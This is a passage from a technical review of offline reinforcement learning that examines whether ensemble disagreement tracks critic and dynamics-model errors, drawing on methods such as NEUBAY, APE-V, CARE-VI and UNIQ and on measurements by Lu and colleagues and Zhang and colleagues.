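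A penalized agent receives $r - \lambda U(a)$ for each pull, where $U(a)$ is the spread of the ensemble's predictions. Suppose the spread is 0.03 for the known arm and 0.3 for the unseen one. Even if the unseen arm's average reward is 0.99, its penalized value is $0.99 - 0.3\lambda$, compared with $0.5 - 0.03\lambda$ for the known arm. If λ is above about 1.8, the known arm has the higher penalized value, so the agent stays with it for all 100 steps. Experience cannot change this, because the ensemble finished training earlier and the penalty would be the same even after 50 winning pulls.

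Without a penalty, an agent with memory learned to try the unseen arm before committing to one of the two. A simple rule that pulls the unseen arm ten times and keeps it only if more than five pulls give a reward illustrates how much exploring can matter. The table gives this rule's expected total reward at the five reward rates used in the paper's tests.

| Average payout of the unseen arm | Known arm only | Ten trial pulls, then choose |
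|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The rule earns 45.1 in the worst case, so the known arm is the better choice under the worst-case objective. The rule averages 62.3 if the five rates are equally likely, which makes the trial the better choice under the Bayesian objective. The learned agent showed the same pattern. Its returns were slightly lower than the penalized agent's when the unseen arm was worse and clearly higher when that arm was better.

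The paper also proves that on some datasets the best Bayesian policy beats the best worst-case policy by a definite margin. The proof uses a similar bandit in which the rarely tried arm is better. It does not show that such datasets are typical.

### Adapting with an ensemble of critics

Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called APE-V, in which each critic stands for one possible environment. The policy receives the current state and a list of weights $b_k$, one per critic, which start out equal. After each real transition, the weights shift toward the critics whose values fit it best:

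$$b_k' \propto b_k \exp(-\delta_k^2), \qquad \delta_k = Q_k(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma Q_k(s',a')\right).$$

The policy maximizes the weighted average $\sum_k b_k Q_k$. It trains on many sets of weights $b_k$ so that it can act sensibly under any that might arise later.

One test places the agent in a room with four doors, where a photograph indicates which door is unlocked. A memoryless policy that misreads the photograph can keep trying the same locked door until time runs out. With five critics, APE-V often escaped even when only one of them identified the unlocked door correctly. A policy that maximized the critics' mean minus a multiple of their spread did worse than a policy with a single critic, and sometimes never reached a door. In one such case, one critic assigned a high value to going right and another to going up, while both assigned a neutral value to standing still, so standing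 still scored highest after the penalty.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, against 75% for a conservative ensemble. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. On D4RL's medium HalfCheetah data, APE-V scored 69.1 and SAC-N 67.5, but on Hopper's medium-replay data, APE-V scored 98.5 and SAC-N 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that D4RL datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open. The D4RL version of APE-V also trained its critics with SAC-N, so these results don't show how it would perform without pessimism.

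### How NEUBAY controls overestimation

NEUBAY, the algorithm from the 2026 paper with the bandit, stays closer to the Bayesian objective. It trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the 100 most accurate. Each rollout uses one model throughout, whereas MBPO-style methods draw a new one at every step. Keeping the model fixed lets the policy learn to recognize which model it is acting in. The actor and critics are recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the episode so far.

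Without a penalty, something else has to stop the critics from overestimating. NEUBAY relies on long rollouts. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the target for the first action is effectively

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat h_H, \hat a_H),$$

where $\hat r$ is a reward predicted by the model and $\hat h_H$ is the history at the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Inflated values at edge-of-reach states therefore matter much less.

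NEUBAY applies layer normalization inside the models to keep their errors from building up over such long rollouts. The normalization limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 test conditions.

NEUBAY also uses disagreement as a stopping rule. It measures the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions and ends a rollout when this exceeds the highest value in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, which adds a large negative reward at its threshold, NEUBAY uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return as usual, so the policy is not penalized for reaching an uncertain state. Earlier offline methods had used similar thresholds to keep rollouts short, with caps of 5 or 16 steps. NEUBAY has no cap except the episode's time limit. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of its rollouts lasted at least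 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

The ablation on rollout length shows a very large effect. The table gives average scores over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

| When a rollout stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| Disagreement above the highest value in the data (NEUBAY) | 80.1 |
| Disagreement above the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| Disagreement above the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| Disagreement above the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
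| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

The 90th-percentile threshold cut rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps, the usual range for earlier methods. With that threshold, NEUBAY scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in the ablation, and the failures came with severe overestimation. The stopping rule beat a fixed rollout length of 256 steps by almost ten points, so disagreement was useful even without a penalty.

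### Results on 33 datasets

The evaluation also uses NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three simulated bodies as D4RL but narrower data. The table compares NEUBAY with the conservative method with the best average on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
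| Adroit hand | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY achieved the best average score to date on seven datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on three of them. It raised the best score on Walker2d's medium data from 95.5 to 106.4, and on one set of hammering data from 5.0 to 14.4. The Walker2d result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 over six runs.

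*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* groups the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. For example, it did poorly on Hopper's medium data and almost never reached the goal in the large ant mazes. The advantage seen in the bandit, whose dataset was as narrow as possible, therefore doesn't carry over to every narrow dataset.

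Strong penalties lowered scores on poor data, as the bandit suggests. Subtracting five times the disagreement, scaled by its average in the dataset, cut the score on HalfCheetah's random data from 37.0 to 1.2. Across the D4RL locomotion datasets, the same penalty lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4.

It is less clear that adaptation produced the good locomotion scores. Removing the policy's memory lowered the average only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. On Walker2d's medium data, the memoryless version scored 112.4, higher than NEUBAY's record. Long rollouts probably explain most of these results. In the four ant mazes where NEUBAY made progress, however, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3. The maze layout is uncertain, and the policy apparently has to learn about it as it moves.

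### The conservative reply

Trying the unseen arm wastes at most ten pulls, but a robot that falls may not get another attempt. The Bayesian objective takes predicted danger into account. If 10 of 100 models predict that an action leads to a loss of 1,000 and the other 90 predict a gain of 50, the average is −55 and the policy avoids the action. The greater risk is a danger that none of the models predicts, because neither the average nor the worst case over the models reflects it. A disagreement penalty may still discourage the action if the predictions vary, even if they are all favourable.

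The NEUBAY paper accepts that developers may want to restore penalties where safety is critical. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise limit their case for adaptive policies to systems that keep improving after deployment. They argue that conservative training can give a good but untested action almost no probability, so the policy rarely tries it in later training and can't learn its value. They add that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse. Their argument about untested actions is a good reason to preserve some variety in a policy that will be trained further, but a much weaker reason to let a policy experiment where a single mistake could be irrecoverable.

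Average-case performance also depends on how closely the ensemble resembles a true posterior. NEUBAY treats its 100 models as equally likely. But outside the data, the models differ partly because of their random initialization, so 30 models predicting a good outcome need not mean a 30% chance of one. NEUBAY's average on D4RL locomotion rose from 65.9 with five models to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. This fits with larger ensembles representing the possibilities better, but it doesn't show that the share of models predicting an outcome matches its probability.

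A Bayesian approach can also be pessimistic about uncertainty. PhyB also starts from a belief over dynamics models, but gives more weight to those that predict low values. Lin and colleagues compare PhyB to a pessimistic form of Thompson sampling, an exploration method that draws one model from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

Finally, NEUBAY still depends on disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. This is less demanding than a penalty, because the spread only has to cross the threshold before the errors become serious. But if all the models make the same mistake, the rollout continues and the policy trains on the error. The rule also works against exploration, since it ends rollouts where the models disagree most and the policy would have the most to learn. In the bandit experiment, rollouts ran for the full 100 pulls. The rule used for the robots would have ended each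 of them at the first pull of the unseen arm, and the estimated value of further pulls would have depended on the critic's extrapolation.

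## Does disagreement show where the predictions are wrong?

A disagreement penalty can't detect a mistake that every member of the ensemble shares, and the main methods assume that such mistakes are rare enough to ignore. Other explanations of why the penalty works don't need this assumption, since a penalty that only grows with distance from the data could also keep a policy away from actions with overestimated values. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ on how closely the ensemble's spread should follow its error, which can be measured.

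### The part of the error that the spread leaves out

Suppose N critics predict values $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$ for an action whose true value is $q$. Let $m$ be their mean and σ their standard deviation. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Q_i - q)^2 = \sigma^2 + (m-q)^2.$$

This equation holds for any set of numbers. The left side is the critics' average squared error. The variance σ² can be computed from the predictions alone, but computing the squared error of the mean, $(m-q)^2$, requires the true value $q$.

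Suppose each critic's error is $b + v_i$, where the bias $b$ is common to all critics and the $v_i$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the mean of $N$ critics is $b^2 + s^2/N$. Increasing $N$ from 5 to 500 makes the second term a hundred times smaller but leaves the first unchanged. The spread across critics estimates $s$ but contains no information about $b$.

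The table works through a choice between two actions, with five critics.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |
| True value | 4 | 7 |
| Mean | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 8 |
| Squared error of the mean | 36 | 0 |
| Mean minus three standard deviations | 9.58 | −1.49 |

The penalized score is higher for A, even though A is worth 3 less than B. The plain mean is also higher for A, but only by 3 points, and the penalty widens the gap to 11. A stronger penalty would not help, because any increase lowers B's score more than A's. The minimum over the critics is also higher for A, at 9.8 against 3 for B.

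Such cases matter more than they would if they turned up at random, because training steers the actor toward them. The penalized score favors actions with a high mean and a small spread, including overrated actions on which the critics agree. The penalty removes the overestimates that the critics disagree about, but not the ones they share. If 100 equally good actions have the same spread and shared errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring action is overrated by about 2.5 even in a very large ensemble, as much as with a single critic whose errors are that size.

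How large the shared part is in practice is an empirical question.

### Six penalties against the true model error

The most thorough measurements concern dynamics models. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties computed from the same kind of ensemble, in which each model predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the next state:

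- **Largest predicted deviation**, the penalty in MOPO
- **Largest pairwise difference** between predicted means, the measure in MOReL
- **Ensemble standard deviation**, the spread of all the models' predictions pooled together
- **Ensemble variance**, the square of that quantity
- **Log-likelihood variance**, which draws a next state from one model and measures how much the models differ in the log-probability they give it
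- **Leave-one-out divergence**, which compares one model's predicted distribution with that of the others combined

For a single dimension of the state, the ensemble variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i(\mu_i),$$

the average predicted noise plus the disagreement between means. Only the pairwise difference measures disagreement alone.

Because D4RL's simulators are deterministic, the Wasserstein distance in MOPO's theory reduces to the distance between the predicted and correct next states. Lu and colleagues used the squared error as their ground truth. They mainly reported rank correlation, which is 1 when the penalty ranks all transitions in the same order as their errors. Rank correlation doesn't depend on the penalty's scale, which developers tune anyway.

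In the first test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on the other datasets for the same robot. For instance, a model trained on medium data had to predict transitions generated by a random policy.

The second test used states that policy training produces. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the models for 500 iterations without any penalty, then compared each policy's predicted return with its return in the real simulator. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and generated rollouts with them. They then loaded each state and action from these rollouts into the simulator and recorded the true next state.

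The table gives the rank correlations with squared error, averaged over the training datasets and 12 seeds.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
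| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four penalties clearly contain information about the error, but on HalfCheetah their rank correlations with it all fell by about 0.2 when the states came from exploiting policies. If error and penalty followed a joint normal distribution after a suitable rescaling, the larger of two errors would have the larger penalty 81% of the time at a rank correlation of 0.82 and 72% of the time at 0.61, compared with 50% by chance.

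Adding models to the ensemble raised the correlation in some settings and lowered it in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the penalty. One would expect this if the models share much of the remaining error, but it doesn't prove that they do.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The standard deviation and the variance rank transitions almost identically, yet Lu and colleagues never obtained high returns with the variance on Hopper, while it brought significant gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring turns penalties of 1 and 10 into 1 and 100, so the worst transitions are penalized more heavily relative to the others. The returns evidently depend on the relative sizes of the penalties as well as their order.

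### Why the exploiting policies matter most

The policies that produced the recorded datasets were never trained against the learned model, so they encounter its errors only by chance. Training a policy inside the model steers it toward errors that raise its predicted return. A penalty that catches 99 out of 100 large errors would look excellent on recorded data, but training could still exploit the one it misses. For ensemble standard deviation, the relevant figures are therefore 0.61 and 0.79, and the 0.82 on HalfCheetah is a poor guide to how the penalty will perform in use.

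Even in the harder test, Lu and colleagues' policies exploited the model but trained without the penalty, so they had no reason to avoid it. Training with the penalty steers a policy toward errors that the penalty misses, which should lower the correlation. But it may also keep the policy in regions where the models have few large errors of any kind. Only measuring the correlation on penalized policies would show which effect is larger.

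It also isn't clear why Hopper held up and HalfCheetah didn't, so there is little basis for predicting which of the two a new task would resemble. Lu and colleagues call the HalfCheetah result relatively poor and conclude that penalties need to better detect the errors that arise in offline training.

### Error or distance from the data?

The same rollouts can be used to test whether the spread mainly measures distance. Lu and colleagues noticed that model errors within a rollout appear as spikes rather than growing steadily, and that the predictions often become accurate again after a spike. The average error over many rollouts still rises with time, because spikes become more likely.

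They then tested how well each penalty detects spikes, meaning the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors. For comparison, they also tested how well the penalties detect state-action pairs that are unusually far from their nearest neighbour in the dataset. The table gives the results for ensemble standard deviation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher penalty than a randomly chosen negative one. Average precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, averaged over thresholds.

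| Positive cases | AUC, model error | AUC, distance | Precision, model error | Precision, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The penalty followed model error more closely than distance from the training data at every threshold. In one Hopper rollout, the model's prediction was wrong at a point where the states and actions closely resembled the training data, and accurate at another point where they were far from it.

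This is the best evidence that an ensemble can do what An and colleagues wanted and spare unfamiliar actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. It also suggests that penalizing model disagreement does more than pull the policy toward the data. But the advantage over distance shrinks to 0.03 in AUC for the most extreme cases, where a penalty matters most. For the top 1% of errors, about three quarters of the alarms were false on average, even though the penalty's precision was some 25 times better than chance. False alarms reduce return by steering the policy away from accurate predictions.

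### Doubts about the dynamics ensembles

Earlier in 2021, Yu and colleagues had been more pessimistic in the COMBO paper, after testing how well MOPO's penalty predicts the true model error on two tasks that require leaving the recorded behaviour, HalfCheetah jumping and running at an angle. They rescaled the error and the penalty to lie between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line to predict the error from the penalty, but the line fitted badly on both tasks. They suggest that inaccurate uncertainty estimates might be the main reason earlier model-based methods did worse than COMBO. On the jumping task, COMBO had a return of 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL.

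The test behind this objection covers only MOPO's penalty, so it doesn't measure disagreement between means. Linear correlation is also a demanding standard, because a penalty can be useful if it ranks the errors correctly. In Lu and colleagues' first test on HalfCheetah, the same penalty had a linear correlation of only 0.55 with the error but a rank correlation of 0.78.

MOPO's ablation gives another reason to doubt the explanation for COMBO's lead. On the jumping task, penalizing the true prediction error worked no better than penalizing MOPO's estimate of it, so more accurate error estimates would apparently not have closed the gap. COMBO may do better because of how it uses pessimism, or the error in the next state may be the wrong thing to penalize.

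Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested calibration, which concerns the size of the predicted uncertainty as well as its ranking. If a model is calibrated, the true outcome falls below its predicted 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. On held-out data for Hopper, the outcomes clustered around the middle of the ensemble's predicted range, so the ensemble overestimated its error. The largest departure from perfect calibration on the medium data was 0.233 for the ensemble and 0.056 for a single autoregressive network, which predicts the dimensions of the next state one after another.

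Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted noise already accounts for its error, so adding the disagreement between members counts some of the uncertainty twice. With MOPO's algorithm, the single network scored 67.0 on Hopper's medium data and the ensemble scored 14.1. They scored about the same on the random data. A single network has no disagreement to measure, so at least on this robot, a penalty can be useful without an ensemble.

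These results have important limits. The held-out transitions came from the same dataset as the training data, so the networks' calibration on the states that a trained policy visits remains unknown. The scores are also for the best policy found during training, selected by its true return. Better calibration went with higher returns across the three kinds of model compared, but two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six.

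An ensemble could also overestimate uncertainty on familiar data while underestimating it elsewhere. It would then discourage the policy from good recorded behaviour but not from relying on bad extrapolations.

### Critics have no recorded answer to learn from

This evidence does not automatically carry over to critics. Researchers can measure a dynamics model's error on held-out next states, but the dataset does not contain the true values a critic should predict, and the critic's training targets are themselves estimates. The true values also change during training because they are the returns of the current policy, whereas the true dynamics stay the same.

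An and colleagues' test on random actions didn't measure whether the critics' predictions for those actions were wrong. Later evidence is suggestive at best. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with the narrow expert and medium-expert data for Hopper, a critic ensemble became overconfident outside the data and was a less useful measure of epistemic uncertainty than on other datasets. A bias shared by the critics would produce this failure.

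*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result from comparing disagreement within one training run with differences between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, the early gap between a run's two critics accounted for 77% of the variation between tasks in how far average values differed across runs. So two critics in one run can substitute for critics from separate runs. But both quantities measure variance, so ten runs that all overrate the same action by the same amount would agree perfectly. Tasks with larger rewards may also score higher on both measures simply because all their values are larger.

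#### Two critics and a floor

The online method *CARE-VI* explicitly accounts for shared error. To build the critic's target, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) draw several candidate actions for the next state and rank them by the mean of two critics minus a multiple of the gap between them. They write that disagreement "measures differential error" and cannot represent a fluctuation that both critics share. They therefore add a fixed floor of 0.05 to the uncertainty, so that it never falls to zero when the critics agree.

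The floor addresses a problem that exists even without shared bias. If two critics have independent normal errors with equal variance, the gap between them is statistically independent of the error in their mean. A near-zero gap at some action is then due to chance and doesn't indicate that the mean is more accurate there. The gap is informative only if some actions are noisier than others, in which case a large gap suggests a noisy action. But the floor is the same for every action, so it can't lower the score of one whose shared error is unusually large.

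Zou and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the penalty with a one-dimensional problem. The true value of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is $1-a^2$, so the best action is 0. Near $a = 0.55$, where the true value is about 0.70, one critic overestimates by 0.45 and the other by 0.225. Ignoring a little random noise, their mean is 1.04, which exceeds the value of 1 at the best action. Subtracting the gap of 0.225 between the critics lowers it to 0.81, so the method correctly chooses 0.

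The penalty works in this example because one critic's error is twice the other's. If both overestimated by 0.45, their mean would be 1.15 and their gap zero, and the wrong action would have the highest penalized score. CARE-VI uses a third critic to check the chosen value, and in the illustration this critic errs in different places from the other two. But in the full algorithm all three critics train toward the same target, so the third may well repeat the others' mistake.

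CARE-VI had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of four simulated robots and three base algorithms. Replacing the part that uses disagreement to rank and screen candidates lowered returns by 4.4% on average. These experiments measured returns, and only the experiments on synthetic problems compared critics with a known true value.

#### Calibration on the critics' own residuals

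UNIQ attempts to put the spread on a meaningful scale. Upadhyay sets aside part of the dataset and computes the Bellman residual of each held-out transition,

$$\left|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)\right|,$$

where $\bar V$ is the ensemble's average estimate of a state's value. UNIQ then divides the spread at every state by a high quantile of these residuals. The procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out errors to set the width of prediction intervals.

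Calibration divides every state's spread by the same number, so it can't change which states have the largest spread. If the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction for a state, its spread will still be small relative to the others after calibration. Upadhyay therefore describes the quantile as a global rescaling, without a guarantee for individual states.

A small residual also doesn't mean a small error in value, because residuals measure whether the estimates are consistent with one another. With γ = 0.99, estimates that are too high by 100 everywhere leave a residual of only 1 in a deterministic environment.

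In a single-run ablation on Hopper's medium-replay data, UNIQ scored 59.3 with the calibration and 16.1 without it. The scale of the spread therefore matters a great deal, but the ablation doesn't show whether the spread was larger in the states where the predictions were wrong. On this dataset, the full method subtracted none of the spread from the critic's targets and used it only to adjust how optimistic the value regression was. Subtracting one standard deviation gave a score of 13.7.

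#### A spread that training can erase

Chenreddy and Delage write that critic ensembles often mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They also warn that the ensemble's spread can vanish. When every member trains toward the same target with a squared loss, the loss is lowest if all members predict the average target. The spread that remains at recorded actions then depends on when training stops and how the developer regularizes the networks. One of their methods preserves some variation by adding a fixed random component to the network and random noise to the training targets.

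The experiments varied the amount of data and how cautious the data-collecting policy was, since a policy that always avoids some action leaves a gap that more data from that policy can't fill. On RiverSwim, a small task with finitely many states, SAC-N scored 47 with the least data. Using an ellipsoid that covered all the critics' predictions raised the score to 55, and using one that covered only 90% of them raised it to 60. Leaving out the most extreme predictions helped, probably by reducing excess pessimism. With a hundred times as much data, all three methods scored 99 or 100. This pattern fits an uncertainty estimate that shrinks as data accumulate. However, the main comparisons are again of returns, which can improve because a penalty is smaller or differently shaped as well as because it is more accurate.

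Some recent work makes more modest claims for disagreement. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the gap between two value outputs to help choose among candidate treatments. The paper calls the gap a ranking signal and states that it is neither calibrated epistemic uncertainty nor a probability that the treatment is safe. The evidence on critics doesn't support a much stronger claim.

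### The experiment that would settle it

The missing measurement is how critic spread relates to return error on the states that the trained policy visits, as optimization continues. Chen and colleagues measured return error on visited states for REDQ, but they did so in online training and did not compare the error with critic spread. Lu and colleagues compared spread with error on policies that exploit the model, but they studied dynamics models rather than critics. Researchers could combine the two designs using existing methods.

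A researcher would train SAC-N, EDAC and MSG offline, continuing well after returns stop improving, and save the policy and critics at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, the researcher would run the policy in the simulator and sample perhaps 1,000 of the states it visits. From each state, the researcher would test ten actions: the policy's own choice, several small steps from it in the direction that raises the penalized score, and some recorded actions from similar states. After each action, the current policy would take over for 500 steps, since a discount factor of 0.99 reduces any later rewards to less than 1% of their value. This comes to five million simulator steps per checkpoint. Stochastic policies would need repeated runs, and for SAC-based critics the measured return would have to include the same entropy bonus as the critics' predictions.

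The researcher should compare spread with error within each state, because the actor chooses between actions there. A correlation across states could be high only because both spread and error are larger in states with larger values. The researcher should also record the sign of the error, since underestimating an action does not lead the actor to choose it, and how often the mean minus the chosen multiple of the spread exceeds the true value. Spread should be compared with distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair as a predictor of error.

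If the spread between critics locates errors, it should predict overestimation better than distance does, including at late checkpoints. If shared bias dominates, the correlation between spread and overestimation should fall during training, and the remaining overestimates should be concentrated where the critics agree. If distance predicts the errors as well as the spread does, an ensemble of critics measures distance using more computation than necessary. Running the same test with shared and independent targets would also show whether MSG's separate targets make disagreement a more accurate guide to errors or only change the size of the penalty.

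## Does the penalized value track the policy's true return?

The penalized value can be useful if it ranks better actions above worse ones, even if disagreement is a poor guide to the critic's errors. The policy can also choose badly when every penalized value is below the true value. A critic can be accurate or inaccurate in the level of its values, their ranking of actions, and the gradient that the actor follows.

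### Level, order and slope

Equal penalties leave the order of the actions unchanged, but unequal ones can reverse it even when every penalized value is a valid lower bound. Suppose the true values of actions A and B are 10 and 9. Penalties of 3 for A and 1 for B reduce these to 7 and 8, so the policy picks B, the worse action.

When a program picks the action with the highest critic value from a finite list, only the ranking of the values matters. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that applying any strictly increasing function to the values leaves the choice unchanged. An actor trained by gradient ascent also depends on the relative sizes of the critic's slopes in different states, because the same weights determine its actions in every state. Suppose two states are equally common, and raising one weight changes the true value by +1 per unit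 in the first and by −1.5 in the second. The total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the weight should fall. A critic that ranks the actions correctly in both states but doubles the slope in the first gives a total of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the weight rises.

A small error in level can also hide a large error in slope. If the critic's error for a one-dimensional action $a$ is $0.1\sin(50a)$, its values are never off by more than 0.1, but its slope can be off by 5. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, prove a bound that depends only on the slope of the error. For a policy that outputs a single action in each state,

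$$\left\|\nabla_\phi J - \widehat{\nabla}_\phi J\right\| \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left\|\nabla_a\left(Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\right)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\right\|.$$

The left side is the error in the actor's update, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's actions change with its weights.

With a disagreement penalty, the actor follows the slope of $m - \beta\sigma$, where $m$ is the critics' mean, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Suppose the mean is exactly right and rises by 1 per unit of torque, while the spread rises by 0.3. With $\beta = 4$, the slope is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the actor reduces torque even though more torque would increase the true return.

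*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) notes that the usual critic loss enforces accurate values but doesn't constrain the correctness or smoothness of their slopes with respect to the action. D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method, MAGE, adds the slope of the target error to the loss, which requires differentiating through a learned dynamics model. Over the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as an otherwise identical method with the usual loss on every simulated task they tried. Training on the slope alone gave degenerate solutions, so MAGE keeps the usual error in its loss. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, estimate the slope from the critic's values at pairs of actions instead of differentiating the critic.

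### Three offline methods compared with an online agent

In *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured level and order for EDAC, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and TD3+BC. They trained policies on D4RL locomotion data and ran them in the simulator. They took the true value of each state-action pair to be the return the policy then collected over a sufficiently long trajectory.

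To compare levels, they computed $(Q_{\text{estimated}} - Q_{\text{true}})/Q_{\text{true}}$ and subtracted the same quantity for a SAC agent trained online. By this measure, EDAC markedly underestimated its values, while CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated theirs despite their pessimistic designs.

Subtracting SAC's error from another method's makes the sign of the result hard to interpret. If SAC's estimates are 15% too low and the other method's are 5% too low, the result is +10%, which looks like overestimation. Dividing by the true value also inflates the errors of policies with returns near zero, which may include those trained on random data.

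EDAC's underestimation isn't a failure in itself, because a lower confidence bound is supposed to be low. The order of the values is a better guide to their usefulness. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement in order with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Five items form ten pairs, so if eight pairs agree and two disagree, the coefficient is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They ran each policy for several episodes, selected groups of state-action pairs with a window sliding along each episode, and averaged the coefficient over ten windows.

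EDAC, CQL and TD3+BC all had significantly lower coefficients than an online SAC agent of comparable performance. A constant shift would leave the coefficient unchanged, so EDAC's problem is more than that.

However, each window follows a single episode, with one action per state, so the coefficient measures whether the critic separates the more valuable moments of an episode from the less valuable ones. It doesn't compare actions within one state. A critic that valued every state correctly but ignored the action would score close to 1, yet the actor would have no gradient to follow. The score could also be low even if the gradient were correct for every action, because the critic's error could be constant within each state but differ between states. When a robot runs steadily, successive values are also nearly equal, so small errors can reverse their order.

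The comparison with SAC also doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. SAC's critics trained on experience from their own policy as it improved, while the offline critics had only the fixed dataset. The lower coefficients might come from missing data, the penalty, or both. Training critics for one fixed policy on the same data, with several penalty strengths, would separate these causes.

### What happened when training continued online

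The offline methods CQL, EDAC and TD3+BC all improved slowly once they could collect new data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate values left over from offline training. Even with the pessimistic part of each algorithm removed at the start of online training, CQL and EDAC still improved slowly, and TD3+BC ended up worse than it had started. This suggests that the distortion remains in the critic's weights after the term that caused it is removed.

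Their own method, SO2, starts from critics trained with EDAC and drops the diversity term. It adds random noise to the next action in each target to smooth out sharp peaks in the values. It also makes ten updates after each round of data collection. After 100,000 online steps, SO2 averaged 98.9 on the 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 75.9 for the next best method. On the four Walker2d datasets, reducing the ten updates to one lowered the average from 95.4 to 81.3, and removing the noise lowered it to 76.5.

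SO2 also generally improved the rank correlation, even when Zhang and colleagues kept the policy nearly fixed, so the better order wasn't just a result of a better policy. Giving the extra updates to the critics alone worked about as well as giving them to both the critics and the actor. These results are good evidence that poor critics were slowing the improvement. They don't show which property of the values mattered, since new data and more updates could improve level, order and slope together. REDQ, whose bias was nearly even across states and actions, also had both new data and many updates.

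### Choosing between trained policies

A developer who trains many policies offline may want to pick one by its critic's value, which depends on how well the critic ranks whole policies. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* with 256 policies per task, on tasks ranging from simple simulated bodies to a humanoid guided by camera images. They measured each policy's true return over 100 episodes and compared it with the critic's average value at the start of an episode.

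The policies came from three algorithms:

- **Imitation** (64 policies), with a critic trained alongside that had no influence on the policy
- **Critic regularized regression**, or CRR (128 policies), which imitates recorded actions but favours those with high values
- **D4PG** (64 policies), whose actor climbs the critic with nothing to keep it near the data

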